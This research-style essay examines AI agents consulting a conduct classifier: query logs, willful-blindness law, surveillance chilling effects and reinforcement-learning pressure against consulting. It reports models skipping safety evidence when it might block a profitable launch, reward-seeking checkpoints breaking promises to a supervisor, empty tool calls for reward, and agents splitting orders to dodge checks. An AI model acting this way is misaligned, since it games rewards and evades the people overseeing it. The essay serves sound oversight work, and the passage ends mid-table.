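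Engineers might ignore patents even without the damages rule. Lee and Melamed (2016), in *Breaking the Vicious Cycle of Patent Damages*, argue that many fields have too many patents, with too many owners, for anyone to check them all in advance. Freilich (2023) describes new technology that lets people review more patents, though sometimes less thoroughly, so this may be changing. The number of patents explains why engineers don't read them, but not why employers would forbid it, so the survey is good evidence that the damages rule deters reading.

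Later rulings have changed the incentive without removing it. For some years, a patent holder who wanted higher damages needed clear and convincing evidence that the infringement was obvious, until the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016). *3 Ways for Engineers to Avoid Willful Infringement*, a guide from Patsnap, which sells patent-search tools, treats the ruling as a reason for companies to worry about what their engineers read.

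Then in 2019 a Texas judge made it riskier for companies to stay ignorant of patents too. Motiva Patents accused the electronics maker HTC of telling its employees not to review other companies' patents. The judge held that such a policy could support a claim of willful infringement through willful blindness, or deliberately avoiding a fact one suspects. The ruling came early in the case and only let the claim proceed. *Willful Blindness*, a guide from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, describes another 2019 case in which the court found no willful blindness.

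A company may therefore face legal risk whether it reads patents or forbids reading them. *Enhancing Patent Damages* argues that the law still discourages reading, and proposes higher damages for companies that recklessly fail to search. In the model above, those damages would make acting without asking less attractive.

Reading a patent differs from consulting a classifier because it often leaves open whether the company's product infringes the patent. The company then knows about the possible infringement without having an answer. A verdict of "unclear" would put an operator in the same position, because the log would show that it knew of the doubt. A "permitted" or "forbidden" verdict at least tells the operator what to do. A classifier that often returned "unclear" would therefore probably deter more questions than one that usually gave a definite answer.

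### What people looked up after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described how the agency collected data from large internet companies on a mass scale. Researchers could then compare what people looked up before and after they learned that the government might be watching.

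Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied 32 months of views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, chosen using a US government list of terrorism-related terms. Penney fitted one trend to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to those afterwards, and measured the sudden change between them.

| Articles | Fall in views in June 2013 |
|---|---|
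| All 48 terrorism-related articles | 34% |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | 24% |
| The 30 articles that raters found most sensitive, after removing an outlier | 26% |
| Articles on domestic security agencies, after removing outliers | 19%, not statistically significant |
| Articles on infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney removed the Hamas article because views of it had soared during two conflicts in Gaza. That choice matters to the conclusion about lasting effects, because after the initial fall, views of the terrorism-related articles kept rising when the Hamas article was included but declined month after month without it.

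The immediate effect is also smaller than the figure in the first row, because traffic to the whole site fell by 15% in the same month. Traffic to the most sensitive articles fell by only about seven percentage points more than traffic to the articles on security agencies. Further correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months widened that gap to 18 points. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, making the fall in June look larger.

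Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's index of search popularity for 282 terms in 11 countries. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures that included how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, searches for the riskier terms fell by about two index points relative to the others. The average index value was 13, and Marthews and Tucker describe the fall as roughly 10%. They found no such change on the same date in 2012, and controlling for news coverage did not change the result.

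The index measures relative popularity, so we can't use it to count the searches people gave up. Many of the terms were also innocuous. The government list included "agriculture", and its terms averaged only 1.6 out of 5 for likely trouble with the government. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the effect small but definite and criticised reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

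*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found that Americans' interest in privacy rose after the disclosures but soon faded, and that few people took up tools such as Tor, which hides a user's location and browsing. It measured whether people looked for information about privacy or protected themselves, while the other two studies measured whether they avoided sensitive subjects. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since someone could stop reading about dirty bombs without installing Tor.

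The evidence suggests that awareness of surveillance deters some lawful reading, probably by a modest amount. Two differences make this finding hard to apply to consultations. A reader loses very little by skipping an encyclopedia article, whereas an operator that doesn't ask may face a sanction, so operators should be harder to deter. But a query log identifies the asker, and *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) explains that watching one person openly sends a stronger signal of interest than collecting everyone's data.

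Researchers could test this more directly by telling a random half of chatbot users that their employer or a regulator may read their questions, then comparing what the two halves ask about the rules they work under. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) examines the related subject of privacy, but worrying about privacy is different from deciding not to ask whether something is allowed.

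### The operator's off switch

An agent need not fear an investigation, so recording its questions may not deter the agent at all. The agents in Xia's experiment nearly always used the optional checking tool, though nothing made it costly to ask. The deterrence works mainly through the operator, which can switch consultation off. (Penalties during training could also teach an agent to ask less.)

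The human evidence is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because most people kept reading when they feared surveillance, while an operator can stop all its agents' questions with one setting. If its agents make 1,000 decisions a year like the one in the model, switching off consultation is worth $1 million to the operator and lets through about 100 forbidden actions that the classifier would have stopped. An operator could also take a milder step, such as telling its agents to ask only about large purchases.

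Query logs are partly meant to discourage probing. Whether they also discourage honest questions depends on how well investigators can tell honest questions from probing. The detector in the previous section flagged 90% of evasive sessions and 1% of honest ones. If each decision were a separate session and every flag led to a $700,000 investigation, the expected cost per session would be $630,000 for an evasive operator and $7,000 for an honest one. The honest operator would keep asking, because the answer is worth $13,000 to it.

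The honest operator would stop asking once the false alarm rate passed about 1.9%. Some signals would have much higher false alarm rates. Under the previous section's assumptions, 63% of honest sessions with 1,000 actions contained three denials in a row. If that pattern were enough to start an investigation, operators with long-running agents would have good reason to turn off consultation.

### Records that protect the asker

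A log can also encourage questions if it protects operators whose agents asked the classifier and followed its answer. Courts already give some protection to defendants who followed a lawyer's advice in good faith, and an operator would need a record to show that its agent had followed the classifier's answer in the same way.

The tax evidence suggests that protection from sanctions may not be enough to encourage questions. A US taxpayer can rely on a ruling as long as the transaction matches the description in the request, yet few taxpayers ask for one. Givati argues that they gain little protection by asking, because the IRS can rarely penalise someone who followed a reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

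Taxpayers do ask for rulings when a mistake would be very expensive. If a company splits off part of its business and the deal fails to qualify as tax-free, both the company and its shareholders can owe tax, and the shareholders may sue the managers. In 2007, such deals and transactions by private foundations together accounted for 123 rulings, about 9% of the total. In the model, the operator would likewise ask despite the record if the expected sanction were $300,000 instead of $150,000.

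Less burdensome investigations could help more than immunity. Suppose the classifier wrongly permits one forbidden action in five. The operator then acts 92% of the time, and does something forbidden 2% of the time.

| Option | Value to the operator |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | $5,000 |
| Ask, with a record and no protection | $1,400 |
| Ask, with immunity for relying on a wrong verdict | $4,400 |
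| Ask, with no immunity but investigations that cost $100,000 | $13,400 |

With immunity alone, the operator is slightly better off not asking. The last option assumes that investigators close a case quickly once they see from the log that the agent described its plan fully and followed the verdict. Operators in heavily audited industries would face many investigations anyway, so a log that helped close them quickly could even reduce the total cost of investigations.

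Keeping consultations confidential would also make asking less risky, but some of the evidence would be lost. Operators have to trust whichever protection a regulator or the classifier's owner chooses before they configure their agents, because an operator that has already switched consultation off will have no cases of its own to show that the protection works.

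## What does it mean when an agent does not ask?

If an operator stops an agent from consulting the classifier, the query log will contain no questions that could be used as evidence against the operator. Some human defendants have similarly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court can treat them as if they had known.

### Willful blindness in the courts

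A leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Jewell testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive a car across the border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. There was evidence that Jewell knew about the compartment, but he denied knowing what was in it. The law punished only people who carried drugs "knowingly", but the trial judge told the jury that it could still convict Jewell if his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth.

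The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they aren't certain of. It relied on the Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on for their criminal laws. Under section 2.02(7) of the code, someone who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false.

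Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, objected that the jury had not been told about the high probability or the exception. He gave the example of a child in Mexico whose mother gives them a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide not to look inside until they get home, but this is innocent unless the child has reason to think it contains drugs. The court's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both safeguards and adds that being careless or foolish is not enough.

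The Supreme Court set out a two-part test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong manufacturer, Pentalpha, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and cleared the product.

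The Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, which the Supreme Court found too weak. Pentalpha still lost, largely because the Court could see no reason for it to withhold information from its lawyer except to create "plausible deniability".

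Pentalpha did ask a question. By the same reasoning, a log can contain evidence of blindness even when the agent consulted the classifier but left out the fact that would have led to a refusal.

These cases were about facts, such as what was in a car, whereas a conduct classifier mostly answers questions about rules. Simons (2022) notes in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that courts have sometimes extended the doctrine to legal questions, such as whether a defendant knew that an export was unlawful. This extension matters only for offences that require knowledge of the law. Simons also cites an Illinois case in which the court found that a shop owner was not willfully ignorant of whether a product was legal, because the owner had shown concern about its legality. A history of honestly consulting the classifier could help an operator in the same way.

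### Is blindness as bad as knowledge?

Kennedy dissented again in Global-Tech, this time alone. He asked whether a lawyer who knowingly lets a client lie in court is no worse than one who avoids finding out that the client is lying. He thought the answer was not obvious and should be left to legislators.

The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch thinks that deliberately avoiding knowledge is in some cases as culpable as having it. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), he imagines the head of a car company who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests, turns down an internal investigation and orders his advisers never to mention the matter again. Sarch would let a court punish the executive as if he had known, but would restrict the doctrine that allows this so that courts don't punish people more than they deserve.

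In Sarch's basic definition, a willfully ignorant person has a serious suspicion and deliberately fails to take reasonably available steps to check it, which excludes someone who forgets to check. Sarch also argues that the Model Penal Code's test for knowledge wrongly leaves out some willfully ignorant people and can include people who aren't willfully ignorant. Someone who sees a 30–40% chance of drugs in a suitcase and deliberately doesn't look is willfully ignorant, but the Code would not count this as knowledge. Someone who sees a 60% chance and has no way to look could count as knowing under the Code, despite doing nothing to stay ignorant.

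A person may also have a good reason for not checking. In one drug case that Simons discusses, a driver said she first became suspicious on a highway, where it was unsafe to stop and search the car. Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but wants courts to narrow it or, preferably, suspend it until research shows they can apply it fairly.

An agent that can get a classifier's verdict in seconds has fewer excuses for not asking than a driver on a highway. Simons describes one argument for treating willful blindness as knowledge, which is that the blind person would probably have gone ahead even if they had known. Investigators could test this by giving a copy of the agent a "forbidden" verdict and seeing whether it still buys the goods.

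### People who choose not to know

Experiments suggest that many people who avoid learning the truth would have behaved better if someone had told them. The best-known design comes from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). In a common version, one person chooses between $6 for themselves and $1 for an anonymous partner, or $5 for each of them.

In a second version, the partner's two payments may be swapped, so that the larger payment for the chooser is also better for the partner. The chooser can click a button, at no cost, to find out whether they were swapped. Dana and colleagues found that people were significantly less generous when they could leave the consequences uncertain. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment designed to control for other explanations.

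*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu, Margarita Leib and others, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. Forty percent of participants avoided the free information. When people could choose not to know, the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower (39% instead of 55%).

If the people who looked acted as they would have if told, the whole fall in generosity came from the 40% who didn't look, and about two in five of those would have been generous had they known. The argument that they would have gone ahead anyway fails for this group, although people may behave differently when more than a few dollars are at stake.

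Some participants may not have bothered to click. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Leib argue that laziness or indifference alone would not make people who chose to look seven points more generous than people who were told. But indifference could produce this gap, because people who don't care about their partners have no reason to click, so those who do click are a more generous group. The fall from 55% to 39% is better evidence against indifference, since indifferent people would take the $6 in both versions. Inattention could still explain part of that fall.

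Vu and Leib think ignorance protects people from feeling selfish. There is little reason to assume an agent needs this protection, but the employee who decides whether the agent can consult a classifier might need it.

### Do language models avoid unwelcome information?

Direct tests on language models are scarce. In the closest one, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models to decide whether to launch systems in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch scored zero. Before launching, the models could inspect safety evidence or skip it.

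When inspection was free and created no obligations, all four models inspected every time. A charge of 60 points cut the rate to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 18% for OpenAI's o3.

Tafveez then made inspection free again but warned the models that inspecting would create a duty to fix any problem and might delay or cancel the launch. GPT-5.5 and Opus still inspected every time, but Sonnet's rate fell to 90% and o3's to 40%. When the warning mentioned the duty but not the possible cancellation, o3's rate rose to 86%. Models had often skipped the evidence before in some of the 50 scenarios, so these figures don't show how often models would skip it in general.

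Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly protecting their payoff, and that the duties that come with knowing did little to deter them. That seems right for three of the four models, but o3 often skipped free evidence when looking might stop the launch. This resembles willful blindness, at least where a problem was likely, because the law would not excuse a person who avoided the truth because it might stop a profitable deal. None of the models' explanations for skipping evidence included a wish not to know, but such explanations can omit the real reason for a decision. o3 is the oldest of the four models, so newer ones may behave differently.

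Some newer models have the opposite problem and read things they should leave alone. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built a puzzle in which agents could travel back in time once, but could not change any fact they had already read about. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna read the record they should have left alone in a quarter to three-quarters of episodes. They seem to have done so because they failed to work out the consequences of reading it, so the experiment is weak evidence about how agents treat unwelcome news. It does suggest that agents commonly read whatever is available, which would make it more informative when an agent does not look.

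Both experiments told the models that the information was there. An agent at work may have to realise for itself that it should ask.

### When a missing query means something

The log has no entry for a query the agent never made, so a reader has to find missing queries by comparing the log with a separate record of what the agent did, such as its purchases. A missing query is informative only if the agent would normally have asked, so the reader also needs to know how often the same model asks in comparable cases.

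The baseline has to come from the same model because models differ so much. Across Tafveez's main scenarios, o3 inspected the evidence 48% of the time and Opus 96%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how high a model's chance of being right had to be before it would usually act instead of passing a decision to a person. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

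Baselines from real use also exist, though not for classifier queries. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code asks its users for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, the category closest to asking whether an action is allowed.

An agent that asks less as the stakes rise would be unusual. All four models Tafveez tested inspected more often when a possible problem was more severe. The inspection rate for o3 rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for serious ones. The likelihood of a problem mattered much less. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points, so an agent that doesn't ask about a likely but minor breach may be behaving normally.

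Suppose a purchasing model normally asks the classifier about 10% of routine purchases and 80% of doubtful ones, such as orders split between two invoices. An agent running on this model makes 40 routine purchases and five doubtful ones, and asks about none of the doubtful ones. Assume also that 1 agent in 1,000 is avoiding unwelcome verdicts, and that such an agent would skip the question for 90% of doubtful purchases.

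| What the records show | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the agent was avoiding verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One doubtful purchase without a query | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| Five without a query, each skipped independently | 1,845 | 65% |
| Five without a query, allowing a 1% chance that the classifier was down throughout | 58 | 5% |

An honest agent skips one doubtful question in five, so one skipped question is almost no evidence of bad intent. Five would be strong evidence if the skips were independent, because an honest agent would then skip all five only 0.03% of the time. But a single cause, such as an outage, could explain all five, and even a 1% chance of an outage is far larger than 0.03%.

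The routine purchases help separate these explanations. If the agent asked about four of them, as the baseline predicts, and received answers, the classifier was probably working and the estimate moves back towards 65%. If it asked about none of the 40, something probably stopped it from asking at all, since an agent that avoids only bad news has no reason to avoid routine questions. An agent that asks about safe purchases and skips the doubtful ones is therefore more suspicious than one that never asks.

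How often the model normally asks matters just as much. If it asked about only 5% of doubtful purchases, 77% of honest agents would ask about none of the five, and the missing queries would be nearly worthless as evidence.

Several innocent explanations could survive this comparison:

- **The agent was confident.** An order that looks doubtful to an auditor may look fine to the agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found models overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and task condition. An agent that actually believed its order was allowed would fall under the Model Penal Code's exception, however poor its reasons. An investigator could ask a copy of the agent how likely it thinks the order is to be forbidden.
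- **The classifier was slow or unavailable.** Outage records would show this. A delay could deter an agent in the same way as Tafveez's 60-point charge, especially if its instructions reward speed.
- **The operator disabled consultation.** The agent's configuration history would show when. If the operator did so just after a run of refusals, the suspicion moves from the agent to the operator. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in a company ignorant, the law can treat the company as having the missing knowledge. A manager who stops an agent from asking might be a similar case.
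- **The agent never learned to ask.** *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes agents that came across a solution to their task and carried on as if they had not seen it. They didn't suspect a trap, but simply failed to register that the solution was relevant. Training may also have taught an agent that asking is costly.

Even if none of these explanations fits, the gaps show only that the agent didn't ask. To meet the Global-Tech test, an investigator would also need evidence that the agent thought a refusal was very likely and acted to avoid it. Such evidence might include a statement in the agent's written reasoning that a verdict could block the order, or a record that the agent removed a reminder to consult.

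### A duty to consult

If a rule required agents to consult the classifier, failing to query it would itself be a breach, and nobody would have to prove why the agent didn't ask. According to Simons, Sarch favours a similar approach for people and would require proof that a willfully blind defendant breached a duty to find out before acting.

The difficulty is deciding when the duty applies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent with accurate confidence should ask a person whenever:

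chance of being wrong > cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake

Suppose a manager's review costs $25 and a forbidden purchase costs $500. The agent should then ask whenever a purchase has more than a 5% chance of being forbidden. If it makes 1,000 purchases, 50 with a 20% chance of being forbidden and 950 with a 0.1% chance, the costs are as follows.

| Purchases reviewed | Cost of the reviews | Expected losses avoided |
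|---|---|---|
| The 50 doubtful ones | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| The 950 routine ones | $23,750 | $475 |

Asking a classifier instead might cost one cent per query, but some queries would end in a wrongful refusal or an "unclear" verdict that a manager has to sort out. If this happened to 5% of the routine queries, the reviews would cost about $1,190, still more than the $475 that asking saves. Requiring the agent to ask about every purchase saves money only if fewer than about 2% of the routine queries reach a manager. Managers who see many needless requests may also stop reading them carefully, as the testers in Anthropic's study of human approvers seem to have done.

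If agents had a universal duty to query the classifier, missing queries would be much stronger evidence that something was wrong. But the queries themselves would no longer suggest that the agent had any doubt, as with queries at a gate.

A narrower duty to ask could apply only when the agent is in doubt, but overconfident agents would then ask too rarely. In the example, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points would ask only when the real chance of a mistake was above 15%. A breach would also be hard to prove, because the investigator would have to show that the agent had doubts.

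Objective triggers avoid this problem. An operator could require a query for any order from a new supplier, any order above $9,000 and any purchase resembling one that the classifier has refused. An investigator could then check for breaches by comparing the purchase records with the log. But an evasive agent could split its orders to stay under a fixed amount, unless the rule counts total purchases from each supplier.

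## Can training teach agents to stop consulting?

An agent may skip a consultation because of how it was trained, even if nobody intended this and the agent has nothing to hide. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If attempts that include a consultation tend to score a little lower, the model will gradually consult less.

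In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same task several times and the program compares the attempts. Suppose the purchasing agent's model attempts an order eight times and consults the conduct classifier in two of them. In one, the classifier wrongly refuses, so the order never goes through. In the other, the order goes through, but the model loses a little reward for the time it spent asking. The six attempts in which the model didn't consult the classifier score highest, so the program makes the model slightly less likely to ask.

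An agent could learn to stop consulting without knowing that it is being scored. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model takes unintended actions that score well, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would score well and acts on that. For example, a well-known game-playing program learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned points, although it had no concept of a reward.

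### A worked example

Suppose a finished task earns a reward of 1, even if the rules forbid it, and 3% of tasks are forbidden. The scorer catches half of all violations and deducts 2 for each one it catches, so a violation costs 1 on average. An agent that never asks earns:

1 − 3% × 1 = 0.97

Another agent always asks and obeys the verdict. The classifier refuses every forbidden task, but also 5% of the permitted ones. Asking costs 0.02, and software that scans the query log flags 1% of askers, who lose 0.5. This agent earns:

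97% × 95% − 0.02 − 1% × 0.5 ≈ 0.90

The agent that always asks is about 0.07 behind. Wrongful refusals account for two-thirds of the gap, and the overhead of asking accounts for most of the rest. The flags contribute only 0.005, so training could teach this agent to stop asking even if nobody read the log.

Always asking scores best only if the expected penalty per violation exceeds about 3.45. The scorer catches half of violations, so it would have to deduct more than about 6.9 for each one it catches.

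The comparison is even more lopsided task by task. Consulting the classifier can only lower the score on a permitted task, and on a forbidden task it raises the score only if the scorer would have caught the violation, which happens in 1.5% of all tasks. Some training methods also rescale scores within each group of attempts, so a difference of 0.02 can have a large effect when the attempts would otherwise score the same.

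A sensible agent would ask only about the tasks it finds doubtful, though. If those are 10% of tasks and include all the forbidden ones, this policy earns 0.964, and the expected penalty needs to exceed only 1.2 for asking to be worthwhile. At the original penalty of 1, asking wouldn't be worthwhile even with perfect judgement, because an agent certain that a task was forbidden would break even on average by going ahead and lose a little by asking first.

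Some scorers don't penalise violations. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, so acting earns a reward in every situation. Similar selection can continue after training, when a customer gives the next job to whichever copy of an agent completed the last one. A platform that cuts off copies for breaking rules selects against violations.

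### Agents trained to make fewer tool calls

No published experiment appears to have penalized an agent for consulting a conduct classifier and tracked how often the agent kept consulting it. The closest evidence comes from experiments that penalized models for using other tools, such as search engines.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, trained models to answer questions using a search engine. Their method, OTC, gives no reward for a wrong answer and multiplies the reward for a correct one by a factor that falls as the model searches more. In one version, a correct answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one and 0.5 with four.

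On one set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model searched 1.04 times per question after this training, compared with 3.28 times when trained only for correct answers. The penalty for searching therefore cut searches by 68%, while accuracy barely changed (44.6% compared with 44.9%). A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same algorithm lost more accuracy, dropping from 40.3% to 35.5% as its searches fell from 1.74 to 1.01 per question.

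The models also searched less on questions from sources they had not trained on. On one such set, a version of the larger model averaged 0.43 searches per question instead of 1.70, so it answered more than half of the questions without searching. Penalizing an agent for consulting about purchases might likewise make it consult less about refunds.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a separate reward for making few calls. Models then raised their scores by making fewer calls without answering correctly. The worked example has the same weakness, because an agent avoids the penalty for asking even when it then does something forbidden.

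Later results are mixed on whether making fewer calls reduces accuracy. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims, adding OTC's efficiency term cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OTC lowered accuracy in mathematics, in one case by 14.2%. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may lead a model to avoid tools altogether before it learns when they help.

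Calls can also fall without an explicit penalty for making them. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model's use of image tools dropped from about 0.63 calls per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12 during training. But in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), rewarding only correct answers raised one model's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 turns. So training doesn't always reduce consultation.

A search can improve the answer the scorer is about to check, so a useful search often raises the agent's score by more than the penalty for making it. A useful consultation usually prevents a violation, which helps the agent's score only if the scorer would have detected the violation. I therefore expect the same penalty to reduce consultations more than searches. Some of that reduction could be harmless, since an agent that has learned the purchasing rules has less need to ask about them.

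### Why traits spread in training

Consulting could decline even if asking cost nothing, because training also changes behaviour that merely tends to accompany high or low scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes a population:

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

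Here, s is how strongly an attempt displays the trait, and ω is the attempt's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. For consultation, s can be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. The second term covers changes in how a given attempt scores on the trait. It is zero here because the update doesn't change whether a given attempt included a question.

Suppose the agent consults in half of its attempts, and an update multiplies the probability of those attempts by 0.98 and of the others by 1.02. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.98 − 0.5 = −0.01, so the consultation rate falls from 50% to 49%. A hundred updates like this could nearly eliminate the habit. The rate would fall the same way whether attempts with consultation scored worse because of the consultation or because agents tend to consult on long, difficult tasks.

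Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model learning arithmetic. Each problem included an answer suggested by a user, but the reward depended only on whether the model was correct. The equation closely tracked changes in how strongly incorrect suggestions swayed the model, which the reward did not directly measure.

In a simpler simulation, they also found that a trait nobody displays cannot spread, even if it would earn more. An agent that has entirely stopped consulting may therefore not start again when developers raise the penalty for violations. Developers might first have to show it examples of consulting.

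Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may be variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if the AI system rarely does it at the start. Consulting a classifier helps only in tasks that provide one, so a general habit of aiming for what the scorer rewards could displace the habit of consulting.

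### Models that side with their grader

A model that does reason about its reward might instead stop asking because it expects no credit for questions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested how much models care about what their grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores a model's output, including monitors that watch the model after release.

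Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

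| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. An agent like this might skip a consultation its operator wants if it believes only finished orders count, or ask scrupulous questions for show if it believes someone is grading the query log.

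The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The o3 versions were also unreleased and had no safety training, so the 87% is a poor estimate of how a commercial agent would behave. The direction of change is more relevant because it suggests that an agent can become more sensitive to its grader as training continues.

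The same method could help an investigator tell whether an agent has lost the habit of consulting the classifier or is making a calculated choice not to. If a copy of the agent starts sending queries once it believes that the grader rewards them, the original was probably skipping them to raise its score. An agent that had merely lost the habit should change much less.

### Remedies and their costs

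In the worked example, developers could make three changes to narrow the gap between asking and not asking.

| Change | Expected penalty at which always asking wins | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.45 | Agents learn not to ask |
| Keep log flags out of the reward | 3.28 | Training no longer discourages probing directly |
| Don't charge for consultation | 2.78 | Agents may ask more than they need to |
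| Cut wrongful refusals from 5% to 1% | 2.16 | Developers need a better classifier |
| All three | 1.32 | All of the above |

Reducing wrongful refusals helps most. A developer could easily do this by making the classifier more lenient, but it would then also permit more forbidden tasks.

Keeping log flags out of the reward barely changes the figures. The stronger reason to do it is that penalising a model for what a monitor detects can teach it to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Developers can still penalise the forbidden purchase itself and read the flags.

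Even with all three changes, never asking still scores highest if the average penalty for a violation is only 1. But developers often build the training tasks and know which ones are forbidden, so they could catch every violation instead of half. The average penalty would then be 2, and always asking would score highest. Catching every violation is harder when agents train on real customers' tasks, because nobody has labelled the forbidden ones in advance.

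Another approach is to reward questions, but rewarding every question produces empty ones. Suppose each question earns a bonus of 0.10. An agent that always asks about the task then earns about 1.00, compared with 0.97 for one that never asks. An agent that asks only whether it may read its own instructions, and then carries out the task without asking about it, earns about 1.05, and each further empty question adds 0.08. The log would fill with questions that are no evidence of what the agent doubted.

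*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for image tools. The model made many redundant calls when training rewarded any tool call, but relatively few when it rewarded only calls that directly affected the answer. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that a bonus of 0.1 for using a tool led one model to make more harmful calls as well as more helpful ones, even though the model received the bonus only when its answer was correct.

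Developers could instead reward a question only if the task is doubtful and the agent describes its plan fully and follows the verdict. In the example, a bonus of just over 0.06 per question would make asking about the doubtful 10% better than never asking. If the classifier wrongly refused 20% of the permitted tasks in that group, the bonus would have to exceed 0.165. Someone also has to decide which training tasks are doubtful, and an agent might learn to make routine plans look doubtful to earn more.

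Rosu and Wang (2026) met this last problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. With simple rewards, it learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but they also had to include harmless models among those it investigated to keep false alarms low. For consultations, the equivalent would be to include many routine tasks on which asking a question earns no reward.

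If rewards establish a good habit, it may last. In the image-tool study, a model first trained with rewards for tool use kept making three to five calls per sample after those rewards ended. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour outside the areas covered in training. Neither result involved a conduct classifier, and a habit of consulting one might still fade if later training penalised the queries.

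A gate would remove the agent's choice to consult, and with it the evidence that choice provides. At the example's error rate, it would also wrongly block almost 5% of all tasks, and every task would have to wait for a verdict. An agent could still learn to describe its plans in whatever way gets them approved. I think gates make most sense for expensive or irreversible actions, with voluntary consultation for the rest.

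### Measuring drift between checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They could check whether consultation is declining by giving every checkpoint the same routine, doubtful and forbidden tasks, with the same classifier and instructions, and counting how often it queries the classifier on each kind of task.

Changes in how often an agent consults need to be measured against a fixed baseline. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that one version of OTC judges efficiency against the fewest calls in the model's own correct attempts, so the baseline shifts as the model changes. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one could similarly miss a long, gradual decline in consulting.

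Fewer questions are not always a bad sign, so developers would also need to record what the agent did.

| Change between checkpoints | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer questions on routine tasks only | The agent has learned which tasks need no question |
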